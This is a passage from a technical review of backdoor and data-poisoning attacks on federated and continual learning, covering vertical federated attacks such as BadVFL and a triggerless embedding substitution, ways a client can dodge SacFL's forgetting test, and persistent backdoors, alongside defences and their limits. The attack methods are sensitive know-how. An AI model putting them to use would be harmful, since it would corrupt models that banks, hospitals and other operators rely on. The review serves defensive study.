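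A filter on the shared part could add protection. Mitra and colleagues applied Krum to the shared layers and reduced the ASR to 2.8%, but the typical error in predicting an engine's remaining life rose from 15.8 to 17.6 flight cycles. Krum's proof does not cover even one attacker among four clients, so this result is purely experimental. For DoBlock, a filter might bring back the original problem, because the infuser is meant to capture differences between domains, so honest clients' infusers may differ a great deal.

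The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Tan and colleagues make: DoBlock stops attacks that were designed for a fully shared model.

### What clients lose without a common classifier

Private classifiers had an advantage in these tests. DoBlock was 8 points more accurate on the digits than plain averaging, probably because each classifier could specialise in its own domain. The main comparison includes no client that trained alone, so it is unclear how much the clients gained from each other. Removing the domain classifier and the scale-and-shift step lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points on the digits and 1.7 on PACS, so local training may account for most of it.

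The drawback is that clients no longer learn classes from one another. A hospital with scans but no diagnoses would receive a style module but nothing that can recognise a disease. If one hospital recorded a new disease, the others could not learn to diagnose it until they had labelled cases of their own. The method seems to tolerate moderate gaps in a client's classes, since clients in the experiments had uneven mixtures. But accuracy fell when Tan and colleagues divided the same data among more clients, which left each classifier with fewer examples.

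New domains are also hard to add, because the domain classifier has a fixed number of outputs and every client must know which domain it belongs to. The experiments included every domain from the start, so they do not show what happens when a client from a new domain joins.

### Telling a new domain from an attack

A system that keeps a common classifier has to decide which unusual updates to accept. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, a survey from October 2026, still lists two errors: rejecting useful minority clients and accepting malicious updates that resemble theirs. It recommends testing defences at several levels of skew and reporting differences in accuracy between clients alongside the attack success rate (ASR).

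A defence can look for a signal that varies little between honest clients. In *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025), clients share only adapters, each made of two small matrices, A and B. Among honest clients, B changed with the data while A stayed fairly stable, so the server uses A to detect poisoning and then combines both matrices. *Defending the Edge* examines the models' internal representations of inputs instead of the distances between updates. It kept backdoor accuracy below 2% on CIFAR-10 at three levels of skew, while Multi-Krum allowed 89% at the most severe level. The skew was in how often each class occurred, so the result may not carry over to differences in style.

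Khan and colleagues look for traces of the trigger itself. They trained a detector on CLIP embeddings (numerical summaries) of clean and poisoned images from one dataset. Each client sends embeddings of its own images, and the server excludes the clients whose embeddings look most suspicious. On five other datasets, this reduced the ASR to between 1.1% and 7.6% without a clear loss of accuracy. However, the detector was trained on the same kind of trigger it was tested on, and the method relies on attackers to send embeddings of the images they really used. The server also excludes a fixed number of clients each round, so it drops honest ones whenever there are fewer attackers than that number. Each test drew all its clients from one dataset, so the tests didn't measure whether the detector can tell an attacker from an honest client in another domain.

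Other methods try to limit the harm from filtering mistakes. *FedSurrogate* (2026) replaces suspicious updates with substitutes instead of dropping them. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) filters updates and then uses CLIP to repair the combined model, so the filter need not catch every malicious update. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was about 2 points lower than that of earlier defences, and its accuracy was about 8 points higher.

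In an experiment in *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025), some clients hold green digits, others hold purple ones, and a malicious group holds green digits whose brightness depends on the digit. A model may learn to classify digits by brightness instead of shape, and an attacker could then change its answer by changing the brightness. The poisoned digits look almost normal and the harmless purple ones look the most unusual, so visible difference is a poor guide to which clients are malicious. The paper's method tries to group clients by the distribution of their embeddings. If each group trains its own model, the backdoor stays out of the other groups' models, but someone still has to work out which group is malicious.

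## A partner that contributes poisoned feature columns

In the two previous cases, the attacker could put false labels on its own data. In vertical federated learning, each party holds different columns about the same people, and a partner that contributes only feature columns has no labels to falsify. Suppose a bank wants to improve its credit model with a retailer's purchase data. The bank knows which customers repaid their loans, but the retailer knows only what they bought. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a real arrangement of this kind, in which WeBank and an invoice agency built risk models for the bank's business customers.

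### How the bank and the retailer train one model

1. The two parties use a cryptographic protocol to find the customers they share, without revealing the others.
2. For each shared customer, the retailer runs its own model on its columns and sends the bank the output, a list of numbers called an embedding. The bank computes an embedding from its own columns.
3. The bank joins the two embeddings and feeds them to a top model, which predicts whether the customer will repay.
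4. The bank compares the prediction with the true label and updates the top model. It then sends the retailer a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each number in the retailer's embedding changed.
5. The retailer uses the gradient to update its own model.

The retailer never shows the bank its purchase data or sees the bank's labels. The trained model stays split between the two companies, so the retailer must also send an embedding for every new loan application.

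This seems to make a backdoor hard to plant. Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023), in *BadVFL*, point out that the attacker cannot see or change the labels, cannot access the top model, and controls only some of the features. If the retailer put a trigger on random customers, it would appear with both outcomes and the model would learn nothing from it. The retailer would have to put the trigger only on customers who repaid, as in a clean-label attack, but it does not know who they are.

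However, the retailer also has an advantage over an ordinary client. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, note that a partner takes part in every prediction, so it can add the trigger itself whenever it likes. It can even add the trigger directly to the embedding, where there are no rules for what counts as a valid value.

### How training reveals the labels

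The gradients in step 4 depend on the labels. Take the simplest top model, a single linear layer with two outcomes. Let p be the predicted probability that a customer repays, y the true outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted), and w the weights that the top model applies to the retailer's embedding h. The gradient of the usual loss is

∂ℓ/∂h = (p − y) · w

If p is 0.7, a customer who repaid produces the gradient −0.3w, and one who defaulted produces 0.7w. These point in opposite directions, so a retailer that knows the outcome for one customer can work out all the others. *LEA* (2026) lists several attacks that read labels from the length or direction of such gradients. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) showed that sending only the average gradient for a batch of customers makes inferring labels harder but does not prevent it.

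The retailer can also use its own model to infer customers' outcomes. Training separates the embeddings of customers with different outcomes, so the retailer can train a small classifier on them using a few labelled customers. *KDk* (2024) describes a more aggressive version, in which the attacker speeds up its own model's learning so that the top model relies on it more.

This second route may be weaker than earlier work suggested. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) measured the label information in each layer and found far less in the partners' models than in the top model. Each partner's model reveals less about the labels as the number of partners grows.

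### Two attacks called BadVFL

In 2023, two groups each published a backdoor attack called BadVFL. Both attacks first infer labels and then tie a trigger to a target class, but they use different methods.

The attack in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) needs one record that the attacker knows is in the target class. The attacker looks for other records whose gradients point the same way. It then overwrites its own columns for these records with columns from random other records and adds the trigger. In the bank's case, the chosen customers would all have repaid, but their purchases would now be random, so the trigger would be the only thing in the retailer's columns that consistently goes with repayment. Overwriting the columns raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 95%.

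Xuan and colleagues split each dataset between two parties and poisoned 1% of the training records.

| Data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 81.0% | 80.7% | 95.0% |
| Larger photos (ImageNet) | 79.6% | 79.5% | 93.2% |
| Breast tissue images (BHI) | 91.9% | 89.5% | 99.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.6% | 85.0% | 99.0% |

The motivating example is a bank that uses an e-commerce company's data to assess loans, but none of the four datasets is financial. The main tests also used a linear top model. On both photo datasets, the attack weakened when the top model had more layers, because the labels became harder to infer from the gradients.

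Even with a linear top model, the gradients are less regular than Xuan and colleagues' derivation implies. It gives the gradient as w_c, the weights of the true class, but the full expression is Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ − w_c, and the first term varies between records because it depends on the prediction. Once the model predicts the training labels well, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and its direction depends mostly on which wrong class still gets some probability. This fits Zhao and colleagues' later finding that gradients reveal the classes only early in training.

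In Naseri and colleagues' attack, the attacker starts with a small labelled dataset, with 40 examples for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Criteo, a dataset of ad clicks. The attacker trains a substitute for the top model and uses it to guess every record's label. It then chooses a source class and a target class, and alters some of its target-class records until their embeddings resemble those of source-class records with the trigger. The top model learns to give such embeddings the target label.

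The attack's success depends heavily on when the attacker stops inferring labels and starts poisoning. On CIFAR-10, switching at round 60 of 100 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 85%. Switching at round 10 gave 35%, because the inferred labels were still poor, and switching at round 90 gave 37%, because few rounds were left for poisoning.

| Share of the target class poisoned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | Criteo |
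| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 93% | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| 10% | 85% | 78% | 74% | 79% |
| 5% | 72% | 64% | 61% | 70% |
| 1% | 61% | 47% | 55% | 58% |

The bottom row looks much worse than Xuan and colleagues' results at 1% partly because the two papers count poisoned records differently. Xuan and colleagues poisoned 1% of all records. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so this is 10% of one class, and the fair comparison is between 95% and 85%. Naseri and colleagues' attack also reduces accuracy more, from 81% to 77% at that level.

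Criteo is the closest of these datasets to the bank's problem because it has numerical and categorical columns and two possible outcomes. The trigger sets half of the attacker's numerical columns to a value outside the normal range. A simple range check would find it, but only the attacker sees those columns.

### An attack that needs no trigger

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Is the Trigger Essential?* that a partner who takes part in every prediction does not need to poison the training. Their attacker follows the protocol during training and only records its embeddings. It then clusters them and uses one labelled example per class to match clusters to labels. When a chosen customer applies for a loan, the attacking retailer replaces the real embedding with one based on the centre of the "repaid" cluster. It enlarges this vector to outweigh the other parties' contributions and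 adds noise so that the fakes are not identical.

A typical embedding of the target class thus replaces the trigger. The training data and the model stay clean, so this is not a backdoor in the sense used so far, although Liu and colleagues call it one. The attack works because the bank relies on an input it cannot check. The attacker does not need to know the top model or anyone else's data.

With four partners (three for Criteo), the triggerless attack had a success rate of 94% on handwritten digits, 86% on clothing images, 85% on CIFAR-10, 89% on CINIC-10 and 100% on Criteo. Three attacks with triggers, including Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL, stayed below 12% on the four image datasets but reached almost 100% on Criteo. The gap is probably largely due to the shortage of labels, since every attacker had only one labelled example per class. Naseri and colleagues reported 77% on CIFAR-10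 with ten parties, but their attacker had 40 examples. The triggerless attack is less affected by wrong label guesses, and it reached 85% on CIFAR-10 despite inferring only about 21% of the labels correctly.

The fake embedding has less effect when there are more partners. On CINIC-10, the ASR fell from 94% with two partners to 78% with eight and 54% with 32. The label holder had no columns in these experiments, which favours the attacker. A bank with informative columns should be harder to mislead, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a partner with unimportant features would be a weak attacker.

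### Results on more realistic data

In most of these experiments, each party receives one piece of a photo. Zhao and colleagues tested nine trigger-based attacks, including both BadVFLs, under the same settings on CIFAR-10 and five datasets that divide more naturally between parties. They averaged the ASR over all target classes and included records that already belonged to the target class. A trigger that did nothing would therefore score 50% with two classes and 33% with three, so the table also includes this baseline.

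| Data | Parties | Useless trigger | Naseri and colleagues | Xuan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10.0% | 15.5% | 57.2% |
| Satellite images | 16 | 25.0% | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| KUHAR (tabular) | 2 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| PTB-XL (mixed data) | 3 | 20.0% | 20.4% | 73.6% |
| Vehicle (tabular) | 2 | 33.3% | 36.6% | 93.3% |
| NUSWIDE (tabular) | 5 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 99.2% |

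Naseri and colleagues' attack had almost no useful effect on the realistic data, while Xuan and colleagues' attack worked on three of the five datasets. More than half of the methods in the benchmark had no official code, so some poor results may come from the reimplementation.

On the satellite images, almost all attacks worked best when the target was the most common class. This is bad for a bank, because most borrowers repay and a fraudster would want the model to predict repayment.

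Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that no existing attack is practical, because a partner would not have labelled examples or even know what the model predicts. That assumption seems too strict for the bank. A retailer negotiating a contract with a lender can probably guess that the model assesses credit, and it may know some customers' payment habits from its own store card. Liu and colleagues argue instead that partners usually share the objective and a few examples before training.

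### Defences during training

The bank can add noise to the gradients it returns, which makes the labels harder to infer. Against Xuan and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, noise with a tenth of that variance lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. Zhao and colleagues found the same inconsistency across their nine attacks. On NUSWIDE, gradient noise lowered the average ASR from 82.8% to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from a useless trigger, and the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally) fell only from 78.1% to 75.9%. On the satellite images, however, the F1 score fell from 63.7% to 41.0%.

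Another approach hides the labels by training on softened versions that make the classes look more alike. This reduced the triggerless attack's ASR only from 94% to 86% on digits and from 85.1% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10. Marvell, which chooses gradient noise to hide labels, reduced it to 80% on digits and 78% on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues explain that the attack still works because the partner's model must produce useful embeddings, which separate the classes. *LADSG* (2025) combines disguised labels with substituted gradients and anomaly detection, but it targets label inference, which the triggerless attack only partly depends on.

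*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* proposes weakening the link between the partner's model and the labels instead. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this link matters, because the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 85% to 99.7% when the attacker added a single layer to its own model. The bank can agree on a model design with the retailer, but it cannot see which model the retailer runs.

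The bank knows the labels, so it can also compare the embeddings it receives for customers with the same outcome and exclude the most unusual ones from training. When Naseri and colleagues tested this against their own attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 85% to 34% and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%, but they had told the server how many records were poisoned. Adding noise to the embeddings reduced the ASR to 58% or 42%, depending on the amount of noise, with almost no loss of accuracy.

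### Checking embeddings during use

None of the training defences can detect a partner who behaves honestly until training ends. For this case, Liu and colleagues tested a defence in which the label holder records the length of the longest embedding each partner sent late in training, then replaces any longer one once the model is in use. This reduced the triggerless attack's ASR to 0.1% on digits and 7% on clothing, but only to 36% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CINIC-10, where embeddings from honest partners vary more.

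*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the parties' embeddings are consistent with one another. During training, a trigger appears only on target-class records, alongside other parties' embeddings of that class. When the attacker later puts the trigger on records from other classes, the embeddings no longer match. To detect this, VFLIP trains a network to predict each party's embedding from each of the others. An embedding receives a vote against it for each prediction it is far from, and the server removes it if the votes exceed half the number of parties. The network then rebuilds all the embeddings from those that remain.

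One of the test datasets, Bank Marketing, is financial. With four parties and an attacker who knew the true labels, VFLIP reduced the ASR of Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL from 92% to 13%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.8%. It reduced the ASR of *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which adds a trigger directly to the embedding, from 100% to 9%. With three attackers among eight parties, the ASR was still only 17% to 18%. An attacker who had to infer the labels did much worse on this dataset, where BadVFL reached an ASR of only 27% without any defence.

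VFLIP assumes that fewer than half of the parties are malicious. Its voting rule does not work for a bank with one partner, because removing an embedding requires more than one vote and, with two parties, an embedding can receive at most one. The bank could change the rule, since it trusts its own columns, but detection would then depend on how well those columns predict the retailer's embedding. If the bank's records could closely predict the retailer's purchase data, that data would add little to the credit model.

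VFLIP also did badly in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. On the vehicle data, it reduced the average ASR to what a trigger with no effect would achieve, but the F1 score on ordinary records fell from 83.7% to 22.4%. On KUHAR, that F1 score fell from 62.8% to 0.3%. The benchmark used the settings for CIFAR-10 on every dataset, which may explain part of the damage, although a bank would not know the right settings in advance either. The detector GBD did better on the vehicle data, with an ASR of 37.6% and an F1 score of 81.1%. But the F1 score on records with a trigger was only 32%, so although the attack often failed, the model still rarely gave the right answer.

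A simpler check, which looks only at the largest value in each embedding, may be more promising. Zhao and colleagues found that it separated malicious embeddings from honest ones almost perfectly whenever an attack worked well. It does not need labels, so the bank could run it on new applications. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on the triggerless attack, and the mixed results of the length check suggest that the simpler check would miss some of the fakes.

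### Checking a partner on entry, and removing one

All of these defences start only once the retailer is sending embeddings, so none checks its columns on entry. The initial matching compares only customer identities. An entry check would need either an auditor with access to the purchase data or a proof that the data passes the check without revealing anything else about it. Such a check could catch crude errors and values outside the normal range, but the retailer could change its columns afterwards. The triggerless attacker would pass any such check because its columns are genuine.

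Removing a partner is also difficult. The top model takes an embedding from every partner as input, so excluding a suspect usually means rebuilding the system from scratch, according to Zhao and colleagues. VFLIP avoids this by removing a suspicious embedding from a single prediction and filling the gap using the other parties' embeddings. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the defence as a whole reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 1.5 to 2.8 points with four parties, depending on the dataset, and by 2.6 to 3.9 points with eight parties, three of them malicious.

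Those figures do not measure the effect of losing a partner permanently, because most honest embeddings stay in the calculation. That effect depends on how much the partner's columns improved the model. The bank can measure it in advance by training a second model on its own columns alone and comparing the two. The second model can also replace the joint one if the retailer comes under suspicion. A label holder with no columns of its own cannot train such a fallback model.

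## A poisoned new task, and a test meant to catch it

The bank in the last section could not check a partner's columns before training on them, but such a check does exist for new tasks. In federated continual learning, tasks arrive one after another, for example when a group of cameras has to recognise new kinds of object. *SacFL* (Zhong, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this setting in which the server tests new tasks for forgetting as a sign of an attack. Training on a new task usually lowers a model's accuracy on old ones, and Zhong and colleagues expect a poisoned task to lower it much more.

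### How SacFL divides the model

Zhong and colleagues first trained a small classifier on five pairs of clothing classes in turn and tracked how its weights changed. The last layer changed far more than the earlier ones, so SacFL splits the model just before it. The earlier layers form the encoder, which turns an input into a list of features and is shared by all clients and tasks. The last layer is the decoder, which turns the features into a label. Each task has its own decoder, and clients keep the old ones to handle inputs from old tasks.

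The server also stores old encoders and decoders, along with proxy data, which are examples from public sources that stand in for the clients' old data.

Nobody tells a client when a new task begins, so the client has to detect the change itself. It runs a sample of its current data through the encoder it has just received, trains for one pass over its data, and runs the same sample through the encoder again. It then sums the absolute differences between the two sets of features. On CIFAR-10, this sum was almost zero while the task stayed the same and rose above 600 when a new task arrived. On clothing images (FashionMNIST) it rose above 20,000, and on Chinese news articles it went from about 5,000 to over 15,000. Zhong and colleagues set the thresholds at 600, 20,000 and 15,000. Because the scales differ so much, an operator would probably have to observe a few real task changes before choosing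 a threshold.

### The server's test

A client that detects a change sends its new encoder to the server after that first pass. The server attaches the old decoders to it, runs the matching proxy data through each pair, and measures how much accuracy has fallen. If the client is starting task j, and earlier tasks have the numbers 0 to j − 1, its score is

Degrade = (1/K) · Σₖ [ (1/j) · Σₜ (Aₖₜ − Ãₖₜ) / Aₖₜ ]

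Here K is the number of clients, Aₖₜ is client k's original accuracy on old task t, and Ãₖₜ is the accuracy with the new encoder. The server treats the task as an attack if the score exceeds 40%.

Suppose one client has two old tasks. Accuracy on the first falls from 80% to 60%, a relative loss of 25%. Accuracy on the second falls from 90% to 45%, a loss of 50%. The score is 37.5%, so the new task passes. If accuracy on the second task had fallen to 36%, the score would be 42.5% and the server would flag the new task.

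After a task is flagged, the client continues training but penalizes changes that move the encoder's outputs away from those of the previous task's encoder. The server switches from averaging to Krum until the next task arrives, and it does not store the flagged task's decoder.

### Where the 40% comes from

Zhong and colleagues chose the threshold from five-task runs in which the second task was poisoned and the third was benign. The table shows the score at the start of each.

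| Attack | Data | Poisoned task | Benign task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped labels | CIFAR-10 | 65% | 39% |
| Flipped labels | FashionMNIST | 45% | 11% |
| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 61% | 22% |
| Backdoor | FashionMNIST | 70% | 33% |

A threshold of 40% separates the benign scores from the poisoned ones in all eight cases, but one benign score is only one point below it. The benign scores also differ between the two runs, by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on FashionMNIST, so another benign task could easily exceed 40%. Zhong and colleagues chose the threshold and tested the defence on the same two datasets, so the results do not show how often the server would flag benign tasks elsewhere. A benign task very unlike the earlier ones would be most at risk of being flagged, although it may contain the new knowledge the system needs.

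Under the backdoor attacks, the client's encoder lost 61% and 70% of its accuracy on old tasks, which is surprisingly high for attacks meant to go unnoticed. The attackers evidently made no effort to preserve the old tasks, so these scores are weak evidence about a careful attacker.

### How well the defence worked

In a separate test with three tasks, Zhong and colleagues poisoned the second one and measured accuracy across the old tasks.

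| Defence | Flipped labels, CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels, FashionMNIST | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, FashionMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SacFL | 48% | 15% | 41% | 38% |
| Krum | 42% | 11% | 33% | 30% |
| Median of each weight | 43% | 2% | 39% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 47% | 8% | 37% | 15% |

SacFL comes first in every column, but on CIFAR-10 it leads the next-best defence by only 1 and 2 points, which is within the reported spread of 2 to 4 points. Its lead over Krum is larger, at 8 points for both backdoors. Since SacFL itself uses Krum once it has flagged a task, this lead must come from its other parts, such as the separate decoders or the penalty on the encoder.

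The two backdoor columns list accuracy but no attack success rate (ASR), so they show that SacFL limits the damage to old tasks, but not that it removes a backdoor.

### What a client can hide from the test

In Zhong and colleagues' algorithm, the server tests an encoder only after the client's own detector has reported a change, so a malicious client can avoid the test by reporting none. The server also tests the encoder after the first of five local training passes but aggregates the one from the end of the last, so the client can submit a harmless encoder for the test and a different one for aggregation. A malicious client can skip the added penalty too, because the client has to apply it. SacFL is thus better suited to an honest client whose data someone else has poisoned, such as a camera that an attacker has shown manipulated scenes.

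Trinh's (2023) bachelor's thesis, *Tailoring Attacks To Federated Continual Learning Models*, describes clients that do lie about their tasks, claiming to train on the current task but using data from another. In a subtler attack, the client trains on the right task while pushing the model away from what it learned before. Trinh expects these updates to resemble honest ones because both reflect the same task. The attacker here wants the model to forget, so SacFL's score should be a good signal, provided that the server computes it without waiting for a report.

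The server could test every encoder it receives in every round. This would take much more computation, and it would not work with secure aggregation. It would also leave three gaps:

- The server never tests the new decoder. A backdoor that affects only the new task could sit mostly in that last layer and barely change the encoder.
- The score is an average. If a new task wiped out one of ten equally important old tasks and left the others intact, the score would be only 10%.
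- The proxy data contain no triggers, so a backdoor that spares ordinary inputs from old tasks does not raise the score. (A task that is harmful in itself but does not disturb the old ones would pass for the same reason.)

The third gap is the most serious, and experiments on continual learning outside federated systems show how an attacker could use it.

### Attacking an old task through a later one

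Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, trained models on five tasks in sequence. They poisoned only the last task, by adding falsely labelled images equal to 1% of its training data. The trigger was a frame around the image, too faint for people to see. They then put the same frame on test images from the first task, which the models had learned from clean data.

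The table compares accuracy with and without the attack. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) limits forgetting by penalising changes to weights that old tasks depend on. Generative replay also limits forgetting, by training on artificial examples of old tasks alongside the new data.

| Data and method | First task, no attack | First task, attack with trigger | Other four tasks, no attack | Other four tasks, attack |
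| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated digits, EWC | 88% | 10% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Pairs of digits, replay | 96% | 46% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| House numbers, replay | 63% | 14% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, replay | 81% | 40% | 74.3% | 73.3% |

In the last three rows, only one of the first task's two classes carried the trigger, which kept accuracy from falling to zero. The ASR was 98% on house numbers and 99% on CIFAR-10. The other tasks lost at most 3 points on average. A server that tested this model on clean proxy data would measure little more than that loss, far below SacFL's 40%.

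The poisoned task had some overlap with its target. With EWC, all five tasks used the same ten digits at different angles. With replay, the attacker added images from the first task to the data of the last. Anyone inspecting the data would notice pictures of the wrong classes, but in a federation only the client sees the data.

### Backdoors that survive later tasks

A backdoor that passes the entry test might still disappear, as many do, when the model learns other things. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three standard backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. Later training shifted the weights that responded to the trigger, and the attacks failed after two or three more tasks.

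They then designed two persistent backdoor attacks. In the Blind Task Backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss but never sees the data. Every task trained with that code strengthens the backdoor. In the Latent Task Backdoor, the attacker controls the training of one task and has no influence on any other.

The latent attack places the backdoor in the parts of the network that matter most to the task the attacker controls. These parts tend to stay stable, and methods such as EWC protect them. In one test, neurons important to the first task changed by 0.05 on average during four later tasks, compared with 0.36 for neurons chosen at random.

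Guo and colleagues tested the latent attack with six continual-learning methods, two networks and three image datasets. The attack success rate, averaged over the tasks, was between 82% and 95%. On a sequence of ten text-classification tasks, it averaged 93.4% and was still 85% at the end. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 4 to 5 points with the larger image network, which adds little to a forgetting score with a threshold of 40%.

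Two general backdoor defences barely reduced the ASR. SentiNet, which looks for image regions that dominate the model's decision, lowered it from 90% to 89.5%. I-BAU, which searches for possible triggers and retrains the model to ignore them, lowered it to 88%. Guo and colleagues had adapted the attack to evade both, so these figures apply to an attacker who knows which defence the operator uses.

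Their longest sequence had ten tasks, but in *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through as many as 35. Their models classify items in a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. The trigger is a small group of extra nodes attached to an item. The attacker fully controls training on the first task and then leaves.

BadGCL uses a trigger chosen so that the weight changes that plant the backdoor resemble those that improve performance on the first task. When the system later protects what it learned from that task, it also protects the backdoor. Li and colleagues call this the persistence paradox. The table shows their results on a citation dataset after 35 tasks, both in an easier setting, where the model is given the task each input belongs to, and in a harder one, where it must choose among the classes of all tasks.

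| Attack | ASR, task known | Accuracy, task known | ASR, task unknown | Accuracy, task unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 92.8% | – | 78.1% |
| BadGCL | 99.5% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Latent Task Backdoor | 83.2% | 81.6% | 3.0% | 39.3% |

The latent attack may have collapsed in the harder setting partly because Li and colleagues rebuilt it for graphs, whereas Guo and colleagues had designed it for images and text. It also halved ordinary accuracy there, which it did not do in its original tests. BadGCL's result is clearer, since 34 honest tasks barely weakened its backdoor and ordinary accuracy did not reveal it. The strongest of five defences reduced the ASR in the harder setting from 98.7% to 89.4%, but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

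### What carries over to a federation

None of these four attacks was tested in a federated system. The latent attack and BadGCL assume control over all training on one task, whereas a federated client sends only one update among many. Averaging dilutes that update, and honest clients' training on the same task counteracts it. An outsider who supplies the federation's starting model is in a position much closer to that of BadGCL's attacker. The blind attack carries over to federated learning because clients usually run the same training code, so one compromised library could poison all of them at once.

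Umer and Polikar's attack needs far less control. In a federation of 50 clients with equal amounts of data, each holds 2% of the total, so poisoned images amounting to 1% of the total would be half of one client's data. The backdoor might be weaker than in their experiments, though, because federated learning averages the clients' models instead of pooling their data.

The protection against forgetting applies more directly to backdoors. SacFL starts each round of a new task by averaging the current encoder equally with the final encoders of all earlier tasks. If one of those earlier encoders contains a backdoor, it is mixed back in every round, with a weight of one sixth during the sixth task. SacFL also reuses old decoders unchanged, so a poisoned decoder that passed the test would remain in use for its task. A backdoor might not survive the encoder averaging, but Zhong and colleagues did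 not measure this.

### Measuring change, and undoing it

A server could look for unusual changes in the model instead of a drop in accuracy. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tried this in a system without clients. Their attacker applies an ordinary distortion, such as blur, to the images of one task and leaves the labels correct.

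Poisoning one task can also lower accuracy on others. On CIFAR-10, distorting the images in one of the two classes in the third of five tasks lowered final accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones. When the model learned all classes together, the same poisoning did not reduce accuracy on the other tasks' classes. Checking accuracy on the new task is not enough to detect the attack, because operators usually set aside part of the new data for that check, and those images are distorted too.

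Pawlak and colleagues' detector compares each layer's activity before and after training on a task. Its threshold is set from one early task that the operator assumes is clean. If the difference for a later task exceeds the threshold, the system restores the weights from before that task. The detector caught 80% of attacks that distorted every class and 60% of those that distorted half the classes.

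Its false alarms are a bigger problem, because each one would make the system discard an unpoisoned task. Only 8% of the test tasks were poisoned, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 92% of the time. This one was right 92.3% of the time for the first kind of attack and 86.2% for the second. Based on these figures, about half of its alarms were false for the first kind and about 70% for the second.

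A large change may come from a poisoned task, but it may also come from an honest task that corrects the effects of an earlier poisoned one. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) addresses this ambiguity with task-to-task verification, which computes a score from the model's last two updates in a way that cancels out the influence of all earlier tasks. If the score is far above its recent average, at least one of the last two tasks is suspect. The score doesn't identify which one, so the method discards both and returns to the model from before them.

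Hu and Duan divided CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of them. The score rose sharply at each attack, and the method caught all ten. It also caught every attack in a similar test on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely changed during the attacks, so a test based on lost accuracy might have missed them. After the rollbacks, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

They also proved that, for linear regression, if K of T tasks are poisoned, the final error is at most proportional to K²/T, plus a term for ordinary noise that shrinks as tasks accumulate. With 10 poisoned tasks, K²/T is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.1 after 1,000. But if one task in ten is always poisoned, K²/T grows from 1 to 10 instead, and the guarantee becomes useless.

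Hu and Duan show that when attackers poison a constant share of tasks and systematically shift the data, in some cases no method that works by limiting weight changes can guarantee that the model converges. In those cases, the poisoned tasks look statistically the same as genuine changes of task.

The guarantee does not cover backdoors with triggers either, because it assumes that the attacker changes only labels, and a trigger changes the inputs. The attacks in the experiments aimed to slow learning in general. In a federation, the server would have to trust numbers reported by the clients, as with SacFL, because the score depends on second derivatives of the loss on each task's data, which only the clients can compute.

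## Slow accumulation of a backdoor while the data keep changing

Like Hu and Duan's guarantee, filters on client updates can fail when the poisoning never stops. Even a good filter misses some poisoned updates, and a system that follows changing data never stops training, so the misses add up. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this backdoor leakage. Their defence, shadow learning, assumes the main model will end up with a backdoor and checks its suspicious answers, whereas SacFL tries to detect a poisoned task when it enters.

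### How small misses add up

Suppose a server picks 50 clients per round, 3% of all clients are malicious, and the model learns the backdoor after 200 poisoned updates. An average round then includes 1.5 malicious clients, so without a filter the model learns the backdoor in about 133 rounds. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned updates lets through an average of 0.075 per round, which delays this to about 2,700 rounds. The filter looks successful after 300 rounds, when only about 22 poisoned updates have got through, but about 900 get through by round 12,000.

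The example leaves out honest updates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) that these updates dilute a backdoor. A backdoor therefore builds up only if poisoned updates strengthen it faster than honest ones weaken it.

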